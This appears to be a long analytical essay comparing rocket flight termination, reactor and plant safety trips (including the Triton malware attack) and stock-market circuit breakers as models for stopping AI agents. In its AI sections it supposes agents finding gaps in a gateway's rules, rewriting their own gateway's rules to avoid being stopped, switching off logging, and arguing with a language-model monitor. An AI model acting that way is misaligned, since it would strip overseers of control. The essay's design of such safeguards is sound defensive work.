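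A computer can apply only rules based on what its sensors measure. The FAA rejects rules that depend on knowing the future, such as "abort if the rocket will endanger a town", so engineers have to turn them into limits on present position and speed. Another rule, called "obviously erratic", lets an officer destroy a rocket that is plainly misbehaving. In its guidance, the FAA values this rule as a precaution against unforeseen failures but doesn't let operators rely on it for foreseeable ones, because it is unclear when a rocket has broken the rule. A limit on how fast the rocket may rotate catches some of the same failures, and it is clear when a rocket has exceeded it.

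The rules also distinguish a dangerous rocket from one that is only off course. In January 2018, an Ariane 5 took off from French Guiana in the wrong direction, but its satellites still reached orbit. The FAA cites this flight as an example of a rocket that may be working properly apart from a programming error. Under its guidance, such a flight should continue if the risk along its actual path is acceptable.

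The termination unit should be separate from the guidance system so that a guidance fault doesn't also mislead the unit meant to respond to it. When the Titan IV's guidance computer shorted, a safety unit that relied on that computer for the rocket's position could have failed too.

### A stop that needs power

Unlike a train's dead-man control, a rocket's charges are not fail-safe, because they do not explode if the termination unit loses power. Destroying the rocket takes stored energy, a working detonator and enough explosive in the right place.

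Engineers make up for this partly through redundancy and testing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required the termination system to have a predicted reliability of 0.999, or no more than one failure in 1,000 uses, at 95% confidence. It also required an analysis of each single failure that could disable the system. Showing that reliability by firing complete systems would take 2,995 successes in a row, since 0.999 to the power of 2,995 is just under 5%. Engineers don't run that many tests, so they base the figure on an analysis of the components and a statistical model, which can miss faults in how the whole system works together.

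The health rules add protection by ending the flight while the unit still can. For example, if the unit can withstand only a certain level of vibration, the abort has to come before vibration exceeds that level. Similarly, if electrical power becomes too unstable, the unit can fire the charges while it still has enough power to do so.

Designers also choose what happens when the unit itself develops a fault. According to NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024), units for uncrewed rockets are generally designed to destroy the vehicle rather than fail silently, so many unrecoverable faults will end the flight. That could kill astronauts, so a crewed rocket must be able to survive any single fault in the unit. It may also need a delay before the charges fire to let the crew escape.

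### Starship's first flight

On April 20, 2023, SpaceX launched its 120-metre Starship for the first time, from Boca Chica, Texas. Spaceflight Now's *FAA concludes Starship mishap investigation, 63 corrective actions needed before second flight* quotes SpaceX as saying that leaking propellant caused fires at the base of the booster. The fires eventually cut the connection to the main flight computer, and SpaceX lost control of the vehicle. The autonomous safety system still issued its destruct command, and the company said all the detonators fired as expected.

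But the rocket stayed in one piece. O'Callaghan reports that it tumbled for 40 seconds before the atmosphere tore it apart and it exploded. The wreckage fell into the Gulf of Mexico and hurt nobody.

SpaceX said the rocket broke up 237 seconds after engine ignition, but did not answer when Spaceflight Now asked when the destruct command had been sent. If it was sent 40 seconds before the break-up, that would be at about 197 seconds. This roughly fits what Charlie Garcia, a propulsion engineer, saw when he studied the footage frame by frame: venting just after three minutes, possibly from the charges.

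Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, said that the tanks took far too long to rupture and that the system needed a much longer detonation cord. He thought the thicker air lower down had probably helped destroy the vehicle, so it is unclear how much the charges contributed. Garcia suspected that the rocket, the most powerful ever launched, needed a bigger explosion.

The FAA (2023), in a letter to SpaceX, described an "unexpected delay" between the safety system's activation and the rocket's break-up. It accepted the findings of the company's investigation, which listed 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the safety system. Before it could fly again, SpaceX had to show that it had carried out the actions related to public safety, and it said it had "enhanced and requalified" the system. The full report is confidential because it contains proprietary information, so the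 public explanation of why the charges fell short comes mostly from Musk and outside engineers.

The trigger worked, but the rocket took too long to break up. Moving the decision on board saves three to five seconds, while the slow break-up added about 40. The FAA's guidance already counts delay until the abort is "finally accomplished", for example when thrust reaches zero, because a rocket with its engines still running can carry the danger further. In the coast example, 40 seconds under power would move the impact point 200 km.

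An AI developer could make the same mistake by timing only how quickly its monitor sends a stop command. A stop that works on ten agents in a test may take much longer on 10,000. The developer should therefore rehearse it at full scale and measure the time until the last job the agents started has ended.

### Limit lines for an AI agent

Much of the rocket design would suit AI agents. People could set limits before a run, such as caps on spending and deletions or a list of computers the agent may contact. A separate program could enforce them at machine speed, using records from the network or the cloud provider instead of the agent's own reports. If those records stopped arriving, a countdown would start. An agent might also have to pass a gate before moving from a test copy to a live system. The equivalent of a health rule would stop an agent about to change its own permissions or switch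 off its logging, before the monitor lost the ability to act.

Dangerous behavior is harder to recognize in an agent than in a rocket. A rocket's position and speed show where it could land, and physics limits how sharply it can turn. An agent's harmful action may look just like an ordinary one. The same delete command can clear temporary files or destroy the only copy of a company's customer records, and a payment to a fraudster looks much like a payment to a supplier.

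A second AI model could examine the context of each action, but its verdict would be closer to a range safety officer's judgment that a rocket is "obviously erratic" than to a check of whether the rocket has crossed a line on a map. It would also have to be extremely accurate. A thousand agents taking 2 actions a second take about 173 million actions a day, so a monitor that wrongly stopped one harmless action in a million would do so about 173 times a day.

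Limits on spending, deletion and network access resemble a rocket's limit lines, because a program can check whether an agent has crossed one without working out what the agent was trying to do. These limits don't prevent harm an agent can do without crossing them, such as sending a customer a convincing email with the wrong bank details.

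## Plant interlocks and the Triton attack

A rocket's destruct charges need power to fire. Nuclear reactors and chemical plants mostly use the opposite arrangement, called "de-energise to trip", in which engineers wire a shutdown device so that the plant can run only while a current flows. Both kinds of plant rely on interlocks, devices that prevent or end operation unless set conditions hold. A simple one keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open.

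### Rods that fall when the current stops

A reactor's control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them into the core ends the chain reaction. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. According to the *Westinghouse RPS System Description*, electricity in that American manufacturer's plants reaches the drives of the 40 to 60 rod clusters through two circuit breakers. When the reactor protection system opens either breaker, all the drives lose power and the rods drop, which engineers call a scram. The rods are fully inserted within a few seconds, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*.

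Sensors track pressure, temperature, coolant flow and other conditions. For example, if at least two of the four high-pressure sensors read above their limit, two separate sets of electronics each open their own breaker. A powered coil holds each breaker closed, so the breaker also opens if that coil loses power. A second coil opens the breaker when powered, in case the first doesn't work. Plants had trouble with these breakers in the early 1980s. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, credit better maintenance and automatic use of the second coil with fixing the problem.

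Gravity inserts the rods, so the stop doesn't depend on a power supply. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, which covers a different reactor design, therefore doesn't classify the power supply to the rod coils as safety equipment.

A scram alone does not bring a reactor to a safe state, because the fuel keeps producing heat. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university course text, says a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water running. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that protective actions which must continue, such as emergency cooling, depend heavily on electricity, water and other supplies. De-energise to trip therefore works for the control rods but not for the cooling pumps, which need power to keep running.

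### Valves that close when the signal stops

A chemical plant's safety instrumented system has sensors, a controller that applies the shutdown rules, and devices such as valves that carry out the shutdown. If the pressure in a tank rises past the trip point because the ordinary control system fails to bring it down, the safety controller switches off an electrical signal. Without that signal, compressed air no longer holds the shutdown valve open, and a spring closes it. A cut cable or a burst air line also makes the valve close.

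The design doesn't help if a part sticks. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), from the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, gives the examples of electrical contacts that weld together, so that current keeps flowing, and a valve that jams open. Neither fault shows until the plant needs to stop, so staff have to test for such faults regularly. Faults that shut the plant down unnecessarily are obvious.

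Lundteigen points out that fail-safe devices can cause more of these false trips. The IEC 61511 standard requires designers to specify an acceptable rate, but Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, says that safety engineers often focus on missed trips and are unfamiliar with the idea of a false trip rate.

### Safety integrity levels

Each protective function, such as closing a valve at high pressure, has a safety integrity level. For functions that the plant needs no more than once a year, the level limits the average probability that the function fails when needed:

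| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Lundteigen says process plants often need only levels 1 and 2 because they have several layers of protection. Railway signalling has level 4 requirements because nothing else prevents a wrong signal or a wrongly set switch. For functions in frequent or constant use, the standards use the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

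A stop that relies on a human overseer responding to an alarm reaches only the lowest level on this scale. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action 1 time in 10. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might improve that to 1 in 100.

### Two out of three

Kenexis says a single sensor is the most common arrangement, and that designers should add more only if one can't meet their targets. Designers who add sensors then have to choose how many must agree before the plant trips.

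Suppose that each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger. Each also has a 1% chance in any week of sticking at a dangerous reading, which staff correct at the end of the week. If the sensors fail independently, the results are:

| Sensors that must agree | Missed dangers per 10,000 | False trips per 10,000 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 199 |
| 2 of 2 | 199 | 1 |
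| 2 of 3 | 3 | 3 |

With two sensors, the designer can nearly eliminate either missed trips or false trips, but only by doubling the other. Two-out-of-three voting greatly reduces both, because one bad sensor can't cause or prevent a trip by itself. In Kenexis' example, which uses more realistic failure rates, two-out-of-three voting makes missed trips about eight times rarer and false trips about 500 times rarer than they are with a single sensor.

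But sensors don't always fail independently. Three identical sensors may share a design flaw, or one technician may calibrate them all wrongly. Engineers allow for this by assuming that some fraction of faults, called β, affects every sensor at once:

*chance that the group fails ≈ chance that separate faults defeat it + β × chance that one sensor fails*

If β is 10%, two-out-of-three voting in the example misses about 12 dangers in 10,000 instead of 3. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) applies a fuller version of the formula to three pressure sensors, again with β at 10%. In that calculation, shared faults account for about 93% of the group's chance of failure.

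Records from real reactors also show that shared faults account for most of the risk that a scram will fail. Eide and colleagues reviewed about 15,000 events from 1984 to 1995 at Westinghouse reactors. They estimated that the automatic scram would fail about 2 times in 100,000, and attributed roughly 95% of that probability to shared faults. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* (1998) puts the share at about 99% for that manufacturer's reactors. It also attributes 80% of shared faults across the industry to ordinary wear or to parts drifting out of specification.

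In the Westinghouse study, nearly half of the estimated failure probability came from the chance that both electronic cards that tell the breakers to open would fail. Maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant in 1989, but the reactor was shut down at the time and staff found the fault before restarting it. An operator who scrams the reactor by hand bypasses the cards, and including that option cut the estimated failure probability by about 75%. A person can therefore be a valuable backup if the manual switch bypasses the equipment that has failed.

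### Triton

In the summer of 2017, a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia called in Julian Gutmanis, an Australian security consultant. According to Giles (2019) in MIT Technology Review, Gutmanis found malicious software that let hackers take over the plant's safety instrumented systems. Hart Energy reports that the plant had previously been identified as Petro Rabigh, a refinery complex on the Red Sea.

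The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) says that the malware targeted one model of Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controller. The intruders moved through the victim's networks to the controllers and installed malware that gave them remote control. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute.

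According to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the attack was meant to let the plant run unsafely while everything looked normal. This is an allegation from an indictment of one of the institute's employees, and no court has tested it.

Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly in the controllers. Several controllers detected it, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. The Department of Justice counts two automatic emergency shutdowns, which E&E News describes as partial. The FBI says staff investigating the shutdown then found the malware and evidence of the intruders.

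The indictment covers hacking between May and September 2017, but those dates don't establish when the intruders first entered the company's network. According to the FBI, they got into a file server again after the August attack to collect information on how the plant had responded. The Department of Justice alleges that in 2018 they researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them.

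Schneider Electric fixed the weakness in a version of the controller released in June 2018, but in 2022 the FBI warned that plants were still using older versions. It told operators to put safety systems on isolated networks and to connect the computers used to program them only to those networks. Any data that other systems need from the safety controllers should pass through a one-way gateway. The controllers have a physical key switch that allows reprogramming, and the FBI told operators to audit the keys, lock the cabinets and display an alarm whenever the switch is in the "program" position.

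### Faults that someone causes on purpose

A plant's safety case rests on multiplying unlikely events:

*accidents per year = dangerous events per year × chance that the safety system fails*

If the pressure in a vessel becomes dangerous once every 10 years and the trip fails 1 time in 200, an accident should happen about once in 2,000 years. This estimate holds only if the rise in pressure and the failure of the trip are unrelated. An intruder who controls both the process and the safety system can disable the trip and then raise the pressure, so the estimate no longer applies.

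Voting doesn't help much either, because an intruder who can alter one safety controller can usually alter identical ones in the same way. In the earlier formula, this raises β from 10% to nearly 100%. Engineers choose β based on how equipment wears out and how people make mistakes, and neither indicates how often someone will attack the equipment.

An opponent can also look for the rare case in which a device fails. If a trip fails in one situation out of 1,000, that situation will arise by chance about once in 1,000 demands, but an opponent who has found it can produce it every time.

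A safety integrity level of 3 does not measure how well a controller would withstand someone trying to reprogram it. The reliability figures are still the best guide to wear, bad wiring and stuck valves, and the engineering standards also deal with design mistakes, mainly through careful procedures. HSE separately expects plants to prevent unauthorised changes to their protective systems.

### Whether the fail-safe default worked

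Triton could also be read as a success for the fail-safe default. The intruders took over the safety controllers, but the plant still stopped before anyone was hurt, and the shutdown led its owners to discover the intrusion.

When a system stops on any internal fault, an attacker has to alter it without making a single mistake that its self-checks can detect. The Triton intruders made one, and the resulting shutdown led to their discovery. A controller that kept running through faults might have hidden them for longer.

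But the plant stopped because of bugs, which the intruders could have fixed. De-energise to trip protects against the loss of a signal. A controller that an intruder has taken over can keep sending the signal that holds the valves open, just as the horn sequencer at Hoxie kept resetting the alerter while the crew slept. The plant would then not shut down by default, even in a real emergency.

The dates also weaken the reply. The FBI says the intruders used the malware in June 2017 and again in August. If the first of the two shutdowns happened in June, as seems likely, it didn't get rid of them. Operators at a plant with frequent false trips would be especially likely to dismiss such a shutdown as another false trip. Triton is also a single case, and it came to light because the malware failed. Without the bugs, the malware might have stayed hidden until an accident, or indefinitely if the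 plant never needed its safety system.

A fail-safe default can help an attacker who only wants to stop the plant, since breaking almost any part of the system will shut it down. AI agents that stop when their monitor goes down would have the same weakness. Their operators would have to protect the monitor against sabotage or accept that outsiders can halt the agents.

Equipment that nobody can reprogram gives stronger protection. HSE recommends relief valves as one guard against shared faults. A relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough to push it open, whatever the software is doing. Lundteigen says that Norway's offshore regulator requires a manual way, independent of the programmable systems, to trigger an emergency shutdown.

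### Tool access that stays closed

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent of a shutdown valve is a gateway, a separate program that carries out the agent's requests to send emails, change files or make payments. The gateway holds the passwords, and the agent never sees them. It carries out a request only while set conditions hold, such as a current approval for the task and a monitor that is still running. If the gateway crashes, the agent loses its tools. This works only if the agent has no other route to them, such as a spare password in a file.

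HSE's rules on resetting would work well for an agent's gateway. An interlock can reset itself when conditions return to normal, but a trip generally shouldn't. If the log server goes down for a minute, the gateway could close and then reopen automatically. If an agent tries to delete far more files than its task requires, the gateway should stay closed until a person has found out why, because otherwise the agent could try again.

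A plant may need its emergency trip less than once a year, while a gateway might have to refuse requests all day. If 1,000 agents each make one forbidden request a day and the gateway wrongly allows 1 in 1,000, then on average one gets through every day. That failure rate, which is on the border between safety integrity levels 2 and 3, would be far too high for a gateway.

The gateway's mistakes would not be random either. A gap in its rules will let the same forbidden request through every time, and an agent can find that gap while only trying to finish its task. In this respect, the agent is more like an intruder than a worn-out sensor. If it tries a different way around an obstacle with each action, at 2 actions a second it makes 1,000 attempts in just over eight minutes.

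AI monitors that vote can fail together, as identical sensors can. If one monitor misses 1 harmful action in 100, three independent monitors with two-out-of-three voting would miss about 3 in 10,000. Three copies of the same model might still miss nearly 1 in 100, since an action that fools one copy will probably fool the others. A better design would combine different kinds of check, such as an AI model that reads the agent's actions, a simple counter that limits deletions and a person who examines a sample. Any one of these checks should be able to block an action that nobody can undo, even though that means more false trips.

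### A stop the agent can't reprogram

The gateway and the monitor should run on computers that the agent can't change, under accounts that it can't use. Running them as separate programs isn't enough, because the safety system that Triton targeted was already separate from the plant's ordinary controls, and the intruders still reached it over a network path.

An AI agent may be given that path as part of its job. Companies use agents to maintain software and cloud accounts. An agent with administrator rights over the account that hosts its own gateway can rewrite the gateway's rules, either to finish its task or to avoid being stopped.

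The FBI's advice to plants suggests a remedy. Changing the shutdown rules could require a person with a physical security key, working on a computer connected to nothing else. An alarm could sound while changes are possible. This would slow legitimate updates, including urgent ones, so the rules should be simple enough that they rarely need changing.

Staff would also need to test the whole chain, including the part that cuts off the agent's access. In The 61508 Association's example of a plant system with sensors, a controller and valves, the valves account for about 80% of the total chance of failure. The system's estimated failure probability more than doubles when the calculation allows for tests that miss some faults. To run a full test on an agent, staff would trip the gateway during a harmless task and then try every tool.

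The one-way gateway is the hardest part to copy. In a plant, it lets data leave the safety system while keeping commands out. An AI monitor has to take in data to see what the agent is doing, and the agent writes much of that data. A pressure reading can be wrong, but an agent's message can also contain an argument for letting the agent continue, which may sway a monitor that is itself a language model. A program that only counts deletions doesn't have this weakness.

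## Stock-market trading halts

A plant interlock stops a process that its owner controls. A stock exchange has to stop thousands of traders, many of them computer programs, that belong to rival firms and react to one another within milliseconds. It does this with a trading circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move past a set limit. (AI researchers use the same name for an unrelated training method.)

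US exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in one day. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the presidential task force that studied the crash reasoned that trading stops anyway in a bad enough fall, because buyers run out or systems fail, so exchanges do better to plan the stop in advance.

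### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow was down about 9% at its lowest point and rebounded within minutes. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the account by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

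The 9% figure did not limit how fast the program sold. When other traders sold faster, volume rose, and the program's target rose with it. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, automatically paused trading for five seconds. Many traders place "stop orders", which sell once the price falls to a chosen level, and one such sale can trigger another. CME's system pauses trading when a chain of these orders would push the price too far. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. CME then restarted trading with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

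CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credits the pause with letting buyers come in. The timing fits, though there was no similar crash without a pause for comparison. The recovery didn't depend on the original seller stopping, since FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program ran until 2:51. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but worried that five seconds might be too short after major news.

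A five-second trading halt can help during a crash if other trading programs can supply the missing buy orders. Programs can send many orders in that time, although it is too short for people to investigate the cause.

The pause covered only futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Some shares sold for a penny. The market-wide circuit breaker didn't trigger because it then required a fall of at least 10%. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* quotes the SEC's chairman as saying that "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" had made the disruption worse.

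### The American rules today

After the Flash Crash, the exchanges lowered the market-wide limits and introduced price bands for single stocks. These are the main rules at the end of 2026:

| Rule | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide, level 2 | It falls 13% | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide, level 3 | It falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
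| Single stock, regular hours | Price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Pause, normally of 5 minutes |
| Single stock, overnight | Price reaches the edge of a band of about 20% | No trades outside the band, but no automatic pause |

Levels 1 and 2 apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), and each can halt the market only once a day.

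A price band blocks trades at extreme prices but lets other trades in the same stock continue. In regular hours, the band extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes for most large companies' shares, and 10% for most smaller companies' shares. If the price is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses, because the move may reflect real news and traders need time to agree on a new price. The *LULD 2025 Annual Report* from the LULD Plan, the body that runs the bands, found no need to adjust their width.

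The newest rules cover overnight trading. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026) explains that in April 2026 the SEC let the Nasdaq exchange extend trading from 16 to 23 hours a day, five days a week, after approving similar plans from two other exchanges. The exchanges scheduled the first overnight session for 9 p.m. on December 6, 2026. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) cites an estimate that overnight trades on existing private venues made up 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter. With so few buyers and sellers, a single large order can move a price sharply.

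The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets separate price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last ordinary sale as of 7:45 p.m., and the upper limit is 20% above the higher one. A stock that closed at $50 and sold for $52 in the evening could trade overnight between $40 and $62.40. For stocks that closed at $1 or more, each limit must also be at least $3 from the price it is based on.

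The exchange that lists a stock can still halt it overnight if, for example, orders keep arriving outside the band. The halt then lasts until the overnight session ends, so that trading resumes when more traders are likely to be present. The bands end at 4 a.m. because companies often publish news before the market opens, and the bands could keep prices from adjusting to it. Market-wide halts apply only during the regular trading day. S&P 500 futures have their own overnight price limit, which CME widened from 5% to 7% in 2020.

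### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

Halts and bands act on the whole market or on one stock. Regulators rely mainly on pre-trade limits to stop one firm's faulty program. These limits check each order before it reaches the market. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to use them. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also catch orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

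Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on the morning of August 1, 2012. Knight had just updated the program that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused the setting that had once switched on the old code, so new orders arriving at the eighth server started the old code again.

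The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted those shares and had not tested the code since, so the code now kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, it produced over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

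These unwanted positions built up in an account with a limit of $2 million. If they grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its main risk monitor relied on a person watching it, because it sent no automatic alerts. It didn't display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell why.

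If the limit had cut off orders automatically, even after a five-second delay, Knight would have held about $12 million of unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion. At the same rate of loss, it would have lost less than $1 million. The firm knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups had one that automatically shut down certain strategies when they lost too much money.

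Staff suspected the new code and made things worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started the old code on those servers too. They had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code by name, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

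Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### China's four days with a circuit breaker

Unlike Knight's software, human traders can foresee a limit and may change what they do as it approaches. China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) notes that the rule covered rises as well as falls.

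Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* reports that on the first day, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m., which halted trading for 15 minutes. Within six minutes of trading resuming, the loss reached 7% and the market closed for the day. On January 7, the first halt came at about 9:42 a.m., and the market closed for the day at around 10, after roughly three more minutes of trading. That night the regulator suspended the rule, which had lasted four trading days. Shanghai's main index rose 1.97% the next day.

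The regulator said the rule was not the main cause of the fall but had a "magnet effect", according to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*. As prices approached the limit, investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices to the limit sooner.

U.S. stock exchanges halted trading for 30 minutes on October 27, 1997, when the Dow was down about 4.5%. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 the Dow had fallen to the second limit, which closed the market for the day. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group says people in the industry came to believe that the low limits, the small gap between the two limits, and the threat of closure may have added to the selling. The exchanges raised the limits the following year.

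### How a halt can bring itself about

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing work out a mechanism for this in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. According to MIT Sloan, they compared a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. The traders in the model disagree about what shares are worth. While the market is open, the optimists hold most of the shares, partly with borrowed money. They accept the risk because they can sell if the news gets worse. They can't sell during a halt, so they have to sell shares to pay off their loans before it starts, and the only buyers are pessimists who offer less.

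An invented example shows how this feeds on itself. Suppose an index closed yesterday at 100, and trading stops for the day if it reaches 93. After some bad news it would settle at 95 if there were no circuit breaker. Anyone caught in a halt expects to get only 88, the pessimists' price. If traders think a halt has probability *p*, then:

*price today = (1 − p) × 95 + p × 88*

When traders put the chance of a halt at 10%, the price is 94.3. At 20% it is 93.6, which is closer to the limit, so they raise their estimate. At 30% the price would be 92.9, and trading stops. The news justified a price of 95, and the halt rule caused the rest of the fall.

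The price in this example falls even if nobody panics, because each trader is sensibly avoiding a loss. How far it falls depends on the loss from being caught in a halt, which is the gap between 95 and 88. If a halt were short, and traders expected to get 94 afterwards, even a 30% chance of one would lower the price only to 94.7.

### The evidence from March 2020

The American halts got their first real test since the Flash Crash when the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days in March 2020:

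| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

All 9,000-plus stocks and funds stopped trading promptly. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, which the exchanges formed at the SEC's request, measured how much quoted prices jumped from one second to the next. The jumps shrank soon after trading resumed, and the group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Its members were exchanges, the industry's own regulator and large trading firms, so they were partly judging their own system.

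*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. It found larger price swings just after trading resumed, and wider gaps between what buyers offered and what sellers asked. But the halts increased trading and encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most. It concluded that, overall, the halts helped to stabilise the market.

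The working group also looked for a magnet effect, in which a limit draws prices toward it. In 2016, partly because of what had happened in China, a committee advising the SEC had suggested raising the first limit back to 10%. The group disagreed, concluding that the 7% limit had not drawn prices toward it. The index fell 6.07% on March 11 without going on to 7%, and on the four halt days it kept falling after trading resumed.

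Neither point is strong. Since price bands for single stocks began, the index had fallen 6% on only five days, and on four of them it went on to fall 7%. A magnet effect would show up in the minutes before a halt. Once the first halt is over, that limit can't be triggered again until the next day, so traders have no reason to rush to trade before it takes effect. The halt on March 16 came about a second after the market opened, leaving traders almost no time to rush.

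A study from the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, examined detailed records of trades and quotes. It found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, the opposite of what a magnet effect would produce.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the Chinese regulator. The American evidence concerns a 15-minute halt with the next limit six percentage points away. In China, and in the United States in 1997, trading resumed after the first halt close to a limit that would end it for the day. The model predicts a stronger rush there because traders have more to lose if trading stops before they can act. The working group drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, the only American one that still ends the trading day, because the market has never come near it under the present rules.

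### Caps on what an agent can spend and do

Of the four episodes, Knight's is the closest to a runaway AI agent. A simple counter could have stopped it without any understanding of why the program was trading. A company can cap an agent's spending, the total number of actions it takes and the rate at which it takes them. If the overseer needs a known time to step in, the caps also limit how much the agent can lose before then:

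*largest loss = the smaller of (total cap) and (rate cap × overseer's response time)*

Suppose an agent may spend $1,000 a day and no more than $20 a minute. If an overseer takes 30 minutes to stop it, the company loses at most $600. If the company can bear a loss of only $150, it should lower the cap to $5 a minute. A rate cap thus gives the overseer more time to respond before the loss becomes too large. Similarly, a cap of 10 deletions a minute would limit an agent to 300 deletions in that half hour, even if it could otherwise delete 3,600 files.

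Slowing everything an agent does would make it much less useful, so the caps should be tight on payments, deletions and outgoing messages, and loose or absent on reading files.

Knight's mistakes suggest how to build these caps. The count has to happen outside the agent's own software, at a point where the next action can be blocked, because an unrelated change can break a built-in stop, as happened with Knight's old code. A cap should also include commitments that haven't been paid for yet. Knight's position limits left out orders still waiting in the market, and an agent that rents cloud computers may similarly run up a large bill hours before the invoice appears.

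The agents should also have a combined cap, as Rule 15c3-5 requires for a brokerage firm as a whole. A thousand agents that each stay within $20 a minute can together spend $20,000 a minute. The rate also has to be a fixed number. A company that let each agent make up to 9% of the requests on a busy system would repeat the flaw in the Flash Crash selling program, because the agents' own activity would keep raising the limit.

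Another useful check compares a system's outputs with its inputs. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its program with those that had entered it. The equivalent for an agent is to count the actions or helper agents that each assigned task produces, and to pause the agent when the count is far above normal for that kind of task.

### Pauses that give people time

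An agent that reaches a cap could pause in stages, as a market does, instead of shutting down for good. A pause of a few seconds would be enough for a second program to check the agent's recent actions. If that check leaves them unexplained, a pause of 15 minutes or more would let a person look, and, as after a plant trip, the agent should stay stopped until that person has found the cause. A paused agent's pending actions should wait in a queue where the overseer can delete them, just as traders could cancel orders during CME's pause before any more trades happened. The SEC's overnight rule is a good model for halts outside working hours. An agent halted at 2 a.m. could stay halted until staff arrive, provided it stopped at a point where waiting is safe.

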